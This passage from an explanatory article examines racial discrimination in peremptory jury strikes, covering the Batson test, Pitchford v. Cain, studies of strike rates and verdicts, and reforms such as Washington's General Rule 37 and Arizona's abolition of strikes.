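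This was a role-play with one pair of candidates, and most participants were students, so the 24-point gap does not show how often real prosecutors discriminate. The experiment is more useful for understanding the third step. Every explanation was true in that the journalist had written those articles and a prosecutor might object to them. A judge checking for lies would have accepted nearly all of them. Questioning could not have exposed any individual participant, because the effect of race appears only when the two groups are compared. Marshall had worried in 1986 that unconscious racism could lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as sullen and a judge to agree.

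### Comparing struck jurors with seated ones

The best way to expose a pretext is comparative juror analysis. The defense lists the prosecutor's reasons for striking a Black juror, finds the white panel members to whom those reasons also applied, and checks whether the prosecutor struck or even questioned them. If a prosecutor cites a brother's conviction as the reason for striking a Black man but accepts two white jurors with convicted relatives, the conviction probably wasn't the real reason.

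The Supreme Court compared struck Black panel members with accepted white ones in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Dallas case in which prosecutors also reshuffled the panel. The prosecutors had struck ten of the eleven Black panel members still eligible. They said they struck one of them, Billy Jean Fields, because he would not vote for death if the defendant could be rehabilitated. Fields had not said that, and the prosecutors had accepted white panel members who had more doubts about the death penalty than he did. When the defense pointed out the mistake, the prosecutors cited his brother's criminal record instead. The Court held that the white panel members did not have to match Fields in every respect for the comparison to be valid.

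In *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), the prosecutor said he struck a Black college student because the student seemed nervous and might rush to a verdict to get back to his student teaching. The trial was short, and the student's dean had already agreed to help him make up the time. The prosecutor had also accepted a white contractor who had houses to finish and a wife who had just had an operation. The trial judge made no finding about the student's nervousness, so the Supreme Court would not assume that the judge had believed that explanation.

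A Georgia jury with no Black members sentenced Timothy Foster to death in 1987. Years later, his lawyers obtained the prosecutors' file, which was better evidence than a comparison of struck and seated jurors. It listed Black panel members as "B#1" and "B#2" and included the note "No Black church". The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2016. Stephen Bright, who argued the case, told reporters in an article carried by Our Tupelo that most such stories never come out "because nobody ever gets the file".

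A lawyer can weaken a comparison by giving several reasons for a strike, because fewer of the other panel members will share them all. In a later case Evans struck a young man called Carlos Ward, citing his age, his small child, his never having married, his speeding violations and his lack of an opinion on the death penalty. He later argued that the combination mattered, rather than any single trait. Suppose half of 30 white panel members share each of five traits with the struck juror, independently of the others. Fifteen will share any one trait, but on average only about one will share all five. Under *Miller-El*, judges should not demand an exact match, but the decision doesn't specify how close a match must be.

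Comparing jurors also takes time, and the defense has to search notes on dozens of people while the judge waits to swear in the jury. An appeals lawyer with a transcript and several months can do it far better, but some state courts refuse to consider a comparison that the trial lawyer did not make.

### The jury in *Pitchford v. Cain*

The strike against Ward took place at Terry Pitchford's trial. In 2004, Pitchford, who was 18, and Eric Bullins, who was 16, robbed a grocery store near Grenada, Mississippi, and Bullins shot the owner dead. The owner was white and both teenagers were Black. Bullins was too young for the death penalty and received 20 years under a plea agreement. Pitchford had also fired a gun, which was loaded with small pellets, and the state sought the death penalty for him. Evans prosecuted the case and Joseph Loper was the judge. Denning notes in *Case Summary* that both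 had the same roles in the Flowers case.

On February 6, 2006, 126 people came to the courthouse, 40 of them Black. The county was about 40% Black.

| Stage | Black | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the courthouse | 40 | 86 |
| After legal excusals | 35 | 61 |
| After removals for cause | 5 | 36 |
| Seated jury | 1 | 11 |

The counts of Black panel members come from the Equal Justice Initiative, and most of the other counts were calculated by subtraction from Our Tupelo's totals. Removals for cause, mainly death qualification, eliminated 30 of the 35 remaining Black panel members (86%) and 41% of the other remaining members. *Batson* does not cover removals for cause, so the dispute concerned only the five Black panel members left.

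The lawyers could strike only from the twelve lowest-numbered people left, and the next in line moved up after each strike, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. The state used seven strikes and the defense twelve, so 31 people came up for a possible strike. Evans struck a white woman and then four Black panel members in a row. In all, he struck four of the five Black people and three of the other 26. Seven random strikes would remove at least four of the five Black people about one time in 200.

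Alison Steiner, one of Pitchford's lawyers, objected, and Loper agreed that, given the numbers, Evans had to explain his strikes. Evans said that Linda Lee had come back from lunch 15 minutes late and that, according to the police, she had mental problems. He said that Christopher Tillmon and Patricia Tidwell each had a brother with a conviction, and that Ward was too much like the defendant. Loper called each reason race neutral as he heard it, then turned to the defense's strikes. He never asked Steiner to respond or ruled on whether the reasons were genuine.

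She could have pointed out that other panel members had also come back late, and that Loper had already refused to remove Lee for cause because she was "trying real hard to be here". She could also have pointed out that Tillmon was a college graduate who had worked in a correctional facility and strongly supported the death penalty. Evans struck him because of his brother but accepted two white jurors whose relatives had felony convictions. Evans also accepted at least eleven white panel members who shared one or more of Ward's traits, and six of them served.

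When Steiner raised the issue again after jury selection, Loper told her that her objections were already "clear in the record" and that he found no violation. The jury convicted Pitchford and sentenced him to death.

On appeal, Steiner compared the struck Black jurors with the seated white ones in detail. The Mississippi Supreme Court declined to consider the comparison in 2010, ruling that Pitchford had waived it because Steiner had not made it at trial. A federal judge disagreed in 2023 and ordered the state to retry or release him, but a federal appeals court reversed.

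The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Pitchford in *Pitchford v. Cain* on May 28, 2026. Justice Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson joined. He held that the trial judge had skipped the third step, and that the Mississippi court had been unreasonable to find a waiver when the judge had assured Steiner that her objection was on the record. Mississippi argued that she had preserved a *Batson* objection but not an argument about pretext. Kavanaugh replied that objecting to a prosecutor's neutral reasons is an argument about pretext.

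Justice Gorsuch dissented, with Justices Thomas, Alito and Barrett. A 1996 federal law requires federal courts to leave a state court's ruling alone unless it was unreasonable, and he thought this ruling was not unreasonable. Steiner and her colleagues had said only that they wanted to "reserve" their objection. They then repeated their point about the number of Black jurors but never named a white juror for comparison. Gorsuch noted that the same lawyers interrupted the judge freely when they had something to say. One of them later stated that she had "failed to challenge the prosecution's reasons as pretextual".

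That statement is awkward for Pitchford, although lawyers in death penalty cases often confess to mistakes when it might help a former client. Gorsuch's reading of the transcript fairly describes what the defense meant to preserve. It explains the judge's conduct less well, because Loper had to decide whether the prosecutor's reasons were genuine, but he went straight from calling them neutral to finding no violation.

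The Court sent the case back for further proceedings without ordering a new trial or deciding whether Evans had discriminated, according to Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi death row inmate in jury discrimination case*. Twenty years after the strikes, Pitchford won a ruling that someone should have examined the reasons for them. In Our Tupelo's *Law professor*, Matthew Kim calls the decision a missed opportunity because both the majority and the dissent treated the three-step test as effective.

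### When the defense lawyer fails to object properly

Eleven days after *Pitchford*, the Court declined to hear the case of Tony Terrell Clark, another Mississippi prisoner sentenced to death. Sotomayor (2026) wrote in *Clark v. Mississippi* that the prosecution had struck Black panel members at more than five times the rate of white ones. It had specially investigated well-qualified Black panel members but not similar white ones. It had also struck Black people for mild doubts about the death penalty while accepting white people with serious doubts.

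The Mississippi Supreme Court upheld the strikes, partly because Clark's lawyer had not compared the two groups at trial, and declined to make the comparison itself. Clark next argued that his lawyer's failure had denied him the effective legal help the Constitution guarantees. To win that claim, a prisoner must prove both that the lawyer performed badly and that a better performance would probably have changed the result.

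Courts disagree about what a defendant must show when defense counsel failed to make a proper *Batson* objection. Some ask whether the objection would have succeeded. Mississippi's highest court also asks whether the trial would then have ended differently, an approach Sotomayor called "almost certainly wrong". When a defendant raises a *Batson* violation directly and proves it, courts reverse the conviction without asking how another jury would have voted. Mississippi's test also forces the defendant to argue that Black jurors would have voted differently, an assumption that *Batson* forbids prosecutors to make.

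But she agreed that the Court should not take the case. The state court had also found that Clark's lawyer performed adequately, and Clark had not contested that finding, so he would have lost either way.

### How often objections succeed

Researchers and judges have counted the results of appeals in several places. Daniel Pollitt and Brittany Warren reviewed North Carolina's record in 2016, Jeffrey Bellin and Junichi Semitsu covered the federal courts in 2011, and Berkeley Law's Death Penalty Clinic covered California in 2020. The Mississippi count comes from Leslie King, then a justice of the state's supreme court, as reported by Our Tupelo.

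| Courts | Period | Cases | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina appeals courts | 1986–2016 | 114 | 0 |
| California Supreme Court | 30 years to 2020 | 142 | 3 (2.1%) |
| California Courts of Appeal | 2006–2018 | 683 | 18 (2.6%) |
| Mississippi Supreme Court | 1986–2024 | 121 | 5 (4.1%) |
| Arizona appeals courts | before 2022 | not given | 4.4% |
| Federal courts | 2000–2009 | about 270 | about 7% |

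The rows are not strictly comparable because North Carolina's zero refers to cases in which a prosecutor had given a reason for striking a minority juror, while Mississippi's five are rulings in favor of struck Black jurors. North Carolina's highest court found its first such violation in 2022, 36 years after *Batson*.

A low success rate on appeal does not by itself prove that courts tolerate discrimination. Most criminal appeals fail, and a defendant facing a long sentence has little to lose by adding a *Batson* claim, so many of the claims are probably weak. Prosecutors may also have stopped making the most blatant strikes, and appeals data would not show that change. When a trial judge upholds an objection and puts the juror back, the defense has nothing to appeal, so the table omits those successes.

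The same gap distorts a comparison from Mississippi. In the files the reporters reviewed, trial judges blocked strikes against white jurors at least eleven times and strikes against Black jurors only twice. Convicted defendants can appeal rulings that blocked their own strikes, so the files include those rulings but omit most rulings that blocked a prosecutor's strike.

Judges rejected some reasons for striking white jurors, such as body language and employment, that other judges accepted for striking Black jurors, which is better evidence of unequal treatment. According to King, the state's highest court also upheld twelve rulings that protected white jurors. Deference partly explains this, since an appeals court that nearly always trusts the trial judge will uphold rulings in both directions. Even so, Black defendants lost strikes under a rule that the Supreme Court had created to protect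 them. Justice Thomas had predicted in *McCollum* that Black defendants would regret extending the rule to the defense.

Weak claims and deterrence cannot easily explain North Carolina's record. If only one claim in twenty deserved to win, and the courts recognized every one that did, the chance of finding no violation in 114 cases would be about 0.3%. Deterrence also had little effect in Evans's district, where he struck 41 of 42 Black panel members in Flowers's trials after *Batson* became law. Evans said in a deposition that he could strike a white juror for blowing his nose the wrong way but needed a race-neutral reason to strike a Black one. By his own account, the rule affected how he explained his strikes. It may have restrained other prosecutors more, but there is no way to count the strikes they decided not to make.

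### Abolish strikes or abandon the test

Justice Marshall wanted to end peremptory strikes altogether, for the defense as well as the prosecution. He argued in *Batson* that any prosecutor "can easily assert facially neutral reasons" and that trial courts are poorly equipped to second-guess those reasons. Justice Breyer nearly agreed in *Miller-El*. After nearly twenty years of cases, he had concluded that judges could not reliably find the motive behind an instinctive decision. He also pointed to consultants and training materials that taught lawyers to pick jurors by race and sex, and he called on the Court to reconsider the *Batson* test and the peremptory system.

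Dissenting in *Flowers*, Thomas argued that Evans had given adequate reasons for his strikes, and that *Batson* frees properly convicted people because of a wrong to an excluded juror. He would return to the law before *Batson* and let both sides consider race, because jurors may be prejudiced and a Black defendant should be able to strike white jurors he distrusts. He takes seriously a point the Court's other opinions pass over, that race sometimes affects how jurors see a case. But when a panel has few Black members, the prosecutor can often strike them all, while the defense cannot strike all the white members.

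The Constitution does not require peremptory strikes, so states can abolish them, as Justice Marshall proposed, without waiting for the Supreme Court. They can also keep strikes but let courts block one without proof of the lawyer's motive, as Washington did in 2018.

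## Measured effects of strikes on juries and verdicts

Judges rarely find that a strike was discriminatory, but researchers who count strikes across many trials usually find large racial differences. Prosecutors strike Black panel members at about two or more times the rate of others, and defense lawyers do roughly the opposite. The average jury is often about as diverse as the average panel, although some juries differ greatly from their panels. There is less evidence on verdicts, because few studies can separate the effect of the jury from the strength of the case.

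### Whom each side strikes

Studies of strikes need to compare the people struck with those who could have been struck. In 1986, Billy Turner and colleagues reported that 44% of the people struck in 121 trials in a Louisiana parish were Black, compared with 18% of the parish's population. That comparison is weak because the racial makeup of the panels may have differed from that of the parish. Later researchers calculated strike rates, the percentage of each group's eligible panel members whom a party struck, leaving out anyone the judge had removed for cause and anyone the party never had a chance to strike.

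In *The Use of Peremptory Challenges in Capital Murder Trials*, Baldus, Woodworth and colleagues examined 317 Philadelphia trials held between 1981 and 1997. Prosecutors struck an average of 51% of eligible Black panel members and 26% of the others, while defense lawyers struck 26% of eligible Black panel members and 54% of the others. The differences persisted when the researchers controlled for age, occupation, education and some of the answers given in voir dire. The trials took place before and after *Batson*, and the Supreme Court's bans on strikes based on race and sex seemed to have made little difference.

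In *A Stubborn Legacy* (2012), Grosso and O'Brien used similar methods to study 173 capital proceedings in North Carolina, covering all but one of the prisoners on the state's death row in July 2010. Prosecutors struck 636 of 1,208 eligible Black panel members (52.6%) and 1,592 of 6,185 others (25.7%). The gap was about as wide in 2005–2010 as in 1990–1994.

The racial gap in prosecution strikes remained after Grosso and O'Brien accounted for views on the death penalty, which Black Americans are less likely to support. The judge had already removed people who could never vote for a death sentence, but prosecutors could lawfully strike others for milder reservations. Grosso and O'Brien recorded about 65 facts about each person in a random sample of 1,753 panel members, including their views on the death penalty and their experience of crime. Reservations about the death penalty multiplied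 the odds of a prosecution strike by about 11. But when the researchers left out everyone with reservations, prosecutors still struck 44.5% of Black panel members and 20.8% of the others. They then also left out people who were unemployed, knew someone involved in the trial, or had been accused of a crime or were close to someone who had. The rates fell to 39.7% and 19.0%, still a ratio of about two to one.

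In a statistical model that accounted for several traits, the odds of a strike were 2.48 times as high for Black panel members (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 3.58). Someone with a 25% chance of being struck would have about a 45% chance if they were Black and otherwise similar. The raw strike rates give an odds ratio of 3.2, so the other traits in the model seem to explain part of the gap but not most of it.

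Every trial in this study ended in a death sentence. If striking Black panel members makes a death sentence more likely, the study would over-represent trials with many such strikes and exaggerate the gap for capital trials in general.

*It's Still about Race* (DeCamp and DeCamp, 2020) accounted for jurors' stated views by matching Black panel members with white ones who had similar characteristics and had given similar answers in voir dire. It used records that APM Reports journalists had collected on 2,542 panel members in 89 Mississippi trials. Prosecutors were 4.51 times as likely to strike Black panel members as white ones, and the defense was 4.21 times as likely to strike white panel members as Black ones. Among people who said they had been accused of a crime, prosecutors struck 96% of those who were Black and 60% of those who were white, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's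 *Study Finds Mississippi Prosecutors Disproportionately Exclude Black Jurors*.

These trials all came from the district where Doug Evans, who prosecuted Flowers and Pitchford, was chief prosecutor. They are good evidence about his office but perhaps not about others.

For the Jury Sunshine Project, Ronald Wright, Kami Chavis and Gregory Parks (2018) gathered court records on about 1,300 North Carolina felony trials from 2011, with nearly 30,000 potential jurors. Prosecutors removed about 20% of the available Black jurors and 10% of the white ones, while defense lawyers removed about 10% of the Black jurors and 22% of the white ones. The records did not include jurors' answers to questions during selection, so the researchers could not control for their stated views.

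| Trials | Prosecution strikes | Defense strikes | Controls for stated views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, capital, 1981–1997 | 51% of Black members, 26% of others | 26% of Black members, 54% of others | Yes, for some answers |
| North Carolina, capital, 1990–2010 | 52.6% of Black members, 25.7% of others | Not analyzed | Yes, in a sample of about a quarter |
| One Mississippi district, 1992–2012 | Black members 4.5 times as likely | White members 4.2 times as likely | Yes, by matching |
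| North Carolina, felonies, 2011 | 20% of Black members, 10% of white members | 10% of Black members, 22% of white members | No |

The percentages in the table are raw strike rates, and the Mississippi figures come from the matched comparison.

Differences by sex are less consistent. Baldus and colleagues found that both sides in Philadelphia discriminated by sex as well as race. DeCamp's *Gender and the Peremptory Challenge* (2021) compared matched men and women in Mississippi and found only weak differences, none statistically significant.

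### How the seated jury differs from the panel

If prosecutors mostly strike Black panel members and defense lawyers mostly strike white ones, their strikes can offset each other. Rose (1999), in *The Peremptory Challenge Accused of Race or Gender Discrimination*, observed this in 13 felony trials in a North Carolina county. All but one of the 18 defendants were Black. Lawyers struck 42% of eligible Black panel members and 49% of eligible white ones, a difference that chance could explain.

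| | Black panel members | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a strike | 98 | 216 |
| Struck by the prosecution | 29 | 20 |
| Struck by the defense | 12 | 86 |
| Seated, including alternates | 57 | 110 |

Black people made up 32% of those questioned and about 34% of those seated. These shares were close only because the defense used about twice as many strikes as the prosecution. Because the panels were majority white, the defense had to strike many more people to have the same proportional effect. It could do so partly because prosecutors left many of their strikes unused, and partly because one trial had four defendants, each with a separate allotment. In a county where both sides used the same number of strikes, the effects might not have balanced.

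Prosecution and defense strikes also roughly cancelled out in the Jury Sunshine data. Of every 100 eligible Black jurors, prosecutors removed 20 and the defense removed 10% of the rest, leaving 72. The same calculation leaves 70 of every 100 white jurors. But judges removed Black jurors for cause about a fifth more often than white jurors, so the selection process as a whole was not balanced. Diamond and colleagues found that strikes cancelled out in a similar way in their 277 civil trials, so the pattern isn't limited to criminal cases in North Carolina.

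Strikes can change the racial makeup of individual juries even when they don't change the average. In one of Rose's trials, Black people were 40% of the panel and 14% of the jury. In another, they were 35% of the panel and 71% of the jury. DeCamp and DeCamp, in *Racially Imbalanced Peremptory Challenges by the Defense as a Reactionary Process*, similarly found that strikes in 208 Mississippi trials did not significantly change the average proportion of Black jurors but made the proportion vary more from jury to jury. The defense also seemed to adjust its strikes in response to the prosecution's.

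This can happen because striking equal numbers from two groups increases the majority's share. If the prosecution strikes six Black panel members in every trial and the defense strikes six white ones, a panel of 24 with eight Black members produces a jury with two, and a panel with 16 produces a jury with ten. The average Black share across the two trials stays at 50%, but the gap between the juries' shares is twice the gap between the panels'.

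A jury can also match its panel by race and still differ from a random draw in its opinions. Suppose half the panel is Black. The prosecution strikes the six Black members who trust the police least, and the defense strikes the six white members who trust them most. The jury is still half Black, but it has lost people from both ends of the range of opinion. Halper and Kashner point out that studies counting jurors by race cannot detect such changes.

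In capital cases, strikes add to the effect of death qualification. The Death Penalty Information Center summarizes a South Carolina study by Ann Eisenberg in which prosecutors struck 35% of eligible Black jurors and 12% of eligible white jurors. Strikes and death qualification together removed 47% of all Black prospective jurors and 16% of white ones, reducing the Black share of the pool from 21.5% to 14.7%.

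Baldus and colleagues also doubt that the two sides' strikes cancel out. The strike rates in Philadelphia were nearly mirror images, but the researchers concluded that prosecutors were considerably better at controlling the makeup of juries. One possible reason is that a side has an advantage when the group it wants to remove is small. The evidence that strikes cancel out is therefore stronger for averages in ordinary trials than for capital cases.

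### Whether verdicts change

Verdicts can differ between juries of different makeup for reasons other than the makeup. A prosecutor may strike more aggressively when the case is weak or the crime is especially serious, and either could affect the verdict regardless of who sits on the jury. Baldus and colleagues compared death sentences in trials where prosecutors struck Black panel members at above-average and below-average rates. They concluded that the prosecution's advantage in using strikes raised the chance of a death sentence for all defendants and increased racial discrimination in sentencing. They accounted for each defendant's culpability, but prosecutors may have decided how aggressively to strike based on things about the case that the researchers could not measure.

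In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson avoided this problem by studying the panel instead of the seated jury. They used more than 700 felony trials from Sarasota and Lake counties in Florida between 2000 and 2010. Most Florida felony juries have six members, and the panels averaged about 27 people. Few residents of these counties were Black, so more than a third of the panels had no Black members, and many of the rest had only one or two. Whether a defendant got an all-white panel was largely a matter of chance and had nothing to do with the evidence.

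| Panel | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

Juries drawn from all-white panels convicted Black defendants 15 percentage points more often than white defendants, or 16 points more often after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the county and year. The gap disappeared when the panel had at least one Black member, because juries convicted Black defendants less often and white defendants more often.

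The size of the effect is uncertain. If the trials were split evenly among the four groups in the table, the standard error for the change in the gap would be about seven percentage points, so the raw change of 17 points would be consistent with a true effect of about 4 to 30 points. The result also comes from two counties with few Black residents, where the first Black panel member may matter more than an additional one would in Philadelphia.

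Many of the Black panel members in the Florida study never served on the jury. They could still have influenced the verdict, because a prosecutor who strikes a Black panel member has one fewer strike to use on someone else. The study therefore shows that the panel's racial makeup affects verdicts, but it does not isolate what the Black jurors who served contributed to deliberations. Other evidence suggests that the jury's own racial makeup affects its verdict. DeCamp and DeCamp cite Flanagan's finding that acquittal becomes more likely as the number of Black jurors rises. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, who conducted the Florida study, later found that the makeup of panels in Harris County affected sentences.

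These results don't show what would happen without strikes, because lawyers used strikes whatever the makeup of the panel. If the makeup of juries affects verdicts and strikes change some juries' makeup, strikes probably change some verdicts. But the effects may go in opposite directions in different trials, so the overall conviction rate could stay the same. To measure the effect directly, researchers need to compare trials with strikes to similar trials without them. Zeisel and Diamond created such a comparison for twelve trials, and Arizona's abolition of strikes in 2022 provided a much larger one. Halper and Kashner estimate that abolition narrowed the gap in conviction rates between Hispanic and other defendants by about 13 percentage points.

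### Why a gap in strike rates doesn't prove motive

Researchers can control only for what is in the records, which rarely describe a juror's demeanor. Grosso and O'Brien reply that a hidden trait would have to be both common and closely linked to race to explain a gap as large as the one they found. If prosecutors struck 60% of people who seemed hostile and 15% of everyone else, 55% of Black panel members would have to seem hostile, but only 9% of the others, to produce the strike rates that remained after the main exclusions (39.7% for Black panel members and 19.0% for the others). It is hard to believe that people's actual behavior differs that much by race. It is more plausible that lawyers perceive such a difference, but in that case race has influenced their judgment.

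Controlling for jurors' answers can also hide discrimination if prosecutors question Black panel members more closely, as Evans did in the trials of Curtis Flowers. A researcher who compares people with similar answers then treats the results of unequal questioning as neutral facts and underestimates the effect of race.

Strike rates cannot show why race mattered. The same racial gap in strikes could come from a lawyer's hostility towards Black jurors, a belief that they are less likely to convict, or a bias the lawyer does not recognize.

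The data also don't show which strikes were discriminatory. If North Carolina's prosecutors had struck Black panel members at the same rate as everyone else, they would have struck about 310 of them instead of 636. Even if race explains the whole difference, about half of the 636 would have been struck anyway. Under *Batson*, even very strong statistical evidence may therefore not help an individual defendant.

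North Carolina got around this problem in 2009 with its Racial Justice Act, which let death row prisoners seek life without parole by showing that race had been a significant factor in strikes in their county, district or the whole state. The act expressly allowed statistical evidence. In April 2012, a judge found Grosso and O'Brien's study valid and highly reliable, and replaced Marcus Robinson's death sentence with life without parole. According to the ACLU (2024), the analysis was also evidence in a hearing for three other prisoners that October. The legislature repealed the act in 2013, but prisoners who had already filed claims could continue with them.

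One of them was Hasson Bacote. In February 2025, Judge Wayland Sermons found that race had played a key role in his trial. *Decades of jury selection research pay off for MSU law professors* (O'Brien, 2025) describes O'Brien and Grosso's research and testimony as a defining factor in the outcome. The Death Penalty Information Center's *He Looks a Little Like the Defendant* reports that the judge also cited examples from 18 other counties, where prosecutors had commented on jurors' skin shade, used animal imagery to describe them, given false reasons for strikes or treated attendance at a historically Black college as a proxy for race. More than 100 similar claims were pending in North Carolina when he ruled.

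## Stricter tests and abolition: Washington, California, Arizona, Canada and England

Washington's highest court responded to the weakness of *Batson* by letting judges block a strike without deciding the lawyer's motive. California, Connecticut and New Jersey adopted similar tests, while Arizona, Canada and England abolished peremptory strikes. The Washington test has led to more reversals on appeal, but its effect on juries is less clear. In Arizona, juries became slightly more diverse after abolition. Convictions of Hispanic defendants also fell relative to those of other defendants, by more than the change in jurors' ethnicity can easily explain.

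### Washington's General Rule 37

The Washington Supreme Court adopted General Rule 37 in April 2018, after the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union proposed it. The rule applies to both sides in all jury trials. According to the official text, Washington Courts' *GR 37 Jury Selection*, an objection has three steps:

1. A party objects by citing the rule, or the judge raises the issue. Nobody has to point to a suspicious pattern first.
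2. The lawyer who made the strike gives reasons for it.
3. The judge decides whether an "objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in the strike. If so, the judge must deny it.

The judge does not have to find that anyone meant to discriminate. The imaginary observer knows that unconscious and institutional biases, as well as deliberate discrimination, have kept people off Washington juries. A judge can therefore block a strike without accusing the lawyer of lying, even if the lawyer sincerely believes the explanation, as most participants in Sommers and Norton's experiment probably believed theirs.

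Under the rule, judges should also consider whether the lawyer questioned the juror about the supposed problem, asked that juror more or different questions than others, or accepted other people who gave similar answers. Other factors are whether the reason given is associated with a particular race and whether the party has struck one group disproportionately in this case or in earlier ones.

Seven reasons are presumptively invalid because of their history in the state:

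- having had contact with police officers;
- distrusting the police or believing that they engage in racial profiling;
- being close to someone whom the police have stopped or arrested, or who has a conviction;
- living in a high-crime neighborhood;
- having a child outside marriage;
- receiving state benefits;
- not being a native speaker of English.

This list would have made it harder for Doug Evans to justify his strikes at Terry Pitchford's trial in Mississippi, where he cited the fact that two men on the panel had convicted brothers and a third was an unmarried father.

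Under a separate provision, a lawyer who plans to cite a juror's inattention, lack of eye contact, bad attitude or confused answers as the reason for a challenge must warn the judge and the other side so that they can watch for the behavior. The reason is invalid unless the judge or the opposing lawyer corroborates it.

The rule covers only race and ethnicity. In Washington, a lawyer who suspects a strike based on sex must still use the *Batson* test.

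### An inattentive juror in *State v. Bell*

The trial of Shawn Bell, whom Washington prosecutors charged with several violent crimes, shows how far the new test departs from *Batson*. During questioning, juror 39 told the defense lawyer that he hadn't been paying attention and had lost track. The prosecutor struck him for it, and had already struck juror 31, who had also lost track of the discussion and whom the judge apparently took to be white. The judge said he had noticed juror 39's mind drifting, and allowed the strike. The jury convicted Bell.

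The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial in July 2025. In *State v. Bell*, Johnson (2025) noted for the majority that other panel members had asked lawyers to repeat questions and that the prosecutor had not struck all of them. Lawyers had often cited inattention when removing people of color, and juror 39 was one of only two people of color likely to serve. The trial judge's impression did not count as corroboration because he gave no concrete examples of inattention beyond the single lapse.

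The decision also requires appeals courts to apply the test afresh rather than defer to the trial judge as they do under *Batson*. If they find a violation, they must order a new trial without asking whether another jury would have convicted anyway.

Under *Batson*, the strike against juror 31 would have been good evidence that the prosecutor was sincere about juror 39, but the strike against juror 39 still failed under Washington's rule. Johnson acknowledged that the court had made the rule overinclusive so that it would be effective, which means that judges will block some innocent strikes and the state will have to retry some defendants. Blocking a strike probably does little harm, since lawyers are poor at predicting votes, but a retrial is a much greater burden, especially for victims and witnesses.

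Justice Yu agreed with the result but doubted that appeals judges could detect bias from a transcript better than a trial judge could in the courtroom. She also objected that the rule makes judges guess people's race from their names and appearance. Justice Gordon McCloud replied that *Batson* had always required this, and that courts had avoided the difficulty only because they enforced *Batson* weakly.

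### California, Connecticut and New Jersey

Frampton and Osowski observe in *The End of Batson?* (2024) that state courts have made many of these changes through their power to write procedural rules, without announcing new constitutional doctrines or waiting for legislation. California is an exception because its legislature made the change, passing section 231.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure in 2020. The section applies to criminal trials from January 2022 and to civil trials from January 2026.

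McMurdie and colleagues describe the tests in the four states, which differ in wording and coverage.

| Test | A judge must act if | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|
| *Batson* | The lawyer intended to discriminate | Race, ethnicity and sex |
| Washington | An objective observer could view group membership as a factor | Race and ethnicity |
| California | There is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would view it as a factor | Race, ethnicity, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, national origin and religion |
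| Connecticut | The strike legitimately raises the appearance that it was a factor | Race and ethnicity |
| New Jersey | A reasonable, fully informed person would believe that it was the basis for the strike | All groups protected by the federal and state constitutions or state discrimination law |

The choice between "could" and "would" can decide a case. If a judge thinks a reasonable observer would see perhaps one chance in five that race influenced a strike, that is probably enough to block the strike in Washington, but not in New Jersey and perhaps not in California. Washington's court considered "would" and rejected it. González (2022), in *State v. Tesfasilasye*, explained that "could" is more likely to stop strikes that result from unconscious bias. The court reversed the convictions in that case because the trial judge had let the prosecution strike two people of color.

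California's law has a longer list of presumptively invalid reasons than Washington's. A California judge who upholds an objection to a strike can seat the juror, restart jury selection, declare a mistrial or give the objecting party extra strikes.

### More reversals and the search for new reasons

By 2013, Washington's appeals courts had considered more than 40 *Batson* claims and had never reversed a conviction because a trial judge wrongly rejected one. In a later count cited by McMurdie and colleagues, Finley Riordon found one reversal over a strike between 1995 and 2017 and at least eight between the adoption of Rule 37 and 2023.

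The increase in reversals shows that appeals courts are enforcing the new test, but it is a poor measure of what happens at trial. Each reversal means that a trial judge allowed a strike that the rule prohibited. If trial judges applied the rule perfectly, or if lawyers stopped making doubtful strikes, there would be no reversals. Some Washington lawyers reported becoming more hesitant to strike jurors. To measure the rule's effect at trial, researchers would need to compare strike rates before and after 2018. According to Yu, the evidence on whether juries have become more representative is mixed.

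The legal scholar Nancy Marder argues that lawyers may "simply shift" from the listed reasons to the endless supply of unlisted ones, as they learned to do under *Batson*. This objection is weaker against Washington's rule, because an unlisted reason still has to pass the observer test. A lawyer who strikes someone for a new reason can lose the strike if the reason is associated with race, or if white people with the same trait remain on the panel. Under *Batson*, the lawyer could keep the strike by persuading the judge that the reason was sincere.

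Blaine Gibson, a judge in the group that reviewed the draft rule, had the opposite worry. If the question is whether someone "could" see race as a factor, he wrote, "anything is possible", and some judges might deny every strike. Both problems could occur in the same state, because individual judges can apply a vague standard differently. Judges have also applied the rule against defense lawyers, sometimes without waiting for the prosecutor to object.

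### Arizona chooses abolition

In January 2021, the Arizona Supreme Court received two proposals. A working group wanted a rule like Washington's that would also cover sex, religion, disability, age and other traits. Opponents replied that almost everyone belongs to one of those groups, so lawyers could contest nearly every strike. Two appeals court judges, Peter Swann and Paul McMurdie, proposed abolishing peremptory strikes instead. They argued that a Washington-style rule would produce years of litigation over lawyers' reasons and do nothing for citizens sent home "simply because a lawyer dislikes the cut of their jib".

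That August, the court decided to abolish peremptory challenges. Critics had warned that biased jurors would assure the judge that they were fair, and that judges, who have biases of their own, would gain too much power. The court therefore changed the rest of jury selection. It required judges to give lawyers enough time to question the panel and encouraged the use of questionnaires written for the case. Judges should avoid using leading questions to rehabilitate jurors. To remove a juror for cause, a party must show that the person is more likely than not to be unfair, but the two sides can also agree to remove someone.

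Arizona legislators have tried to bring strikes back. KYMA's *Arizona lawmakers move to partially restore jury challenges* (2022) describes a proposal, made weeks after abolition took effect, to restore them in criminal cases. KJZZ's *House committee OKs bill to allow attorneys to reject jurors for any* (2025) reports that a committee approved a bill to restore them in civil cases. Arizona was still the only state to have abolished strikes when Yu urged Washington to follow it in July 2025.

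### Maricopa County before and after

McMurdie and colleagues compared trials before and after abolition in Maricopa County, where over 60% of Arizonans live. McMurdie was evaluating a change he had petitioned for, but most of the figures come from the Arizona Judicial Council, which oversees court policy.

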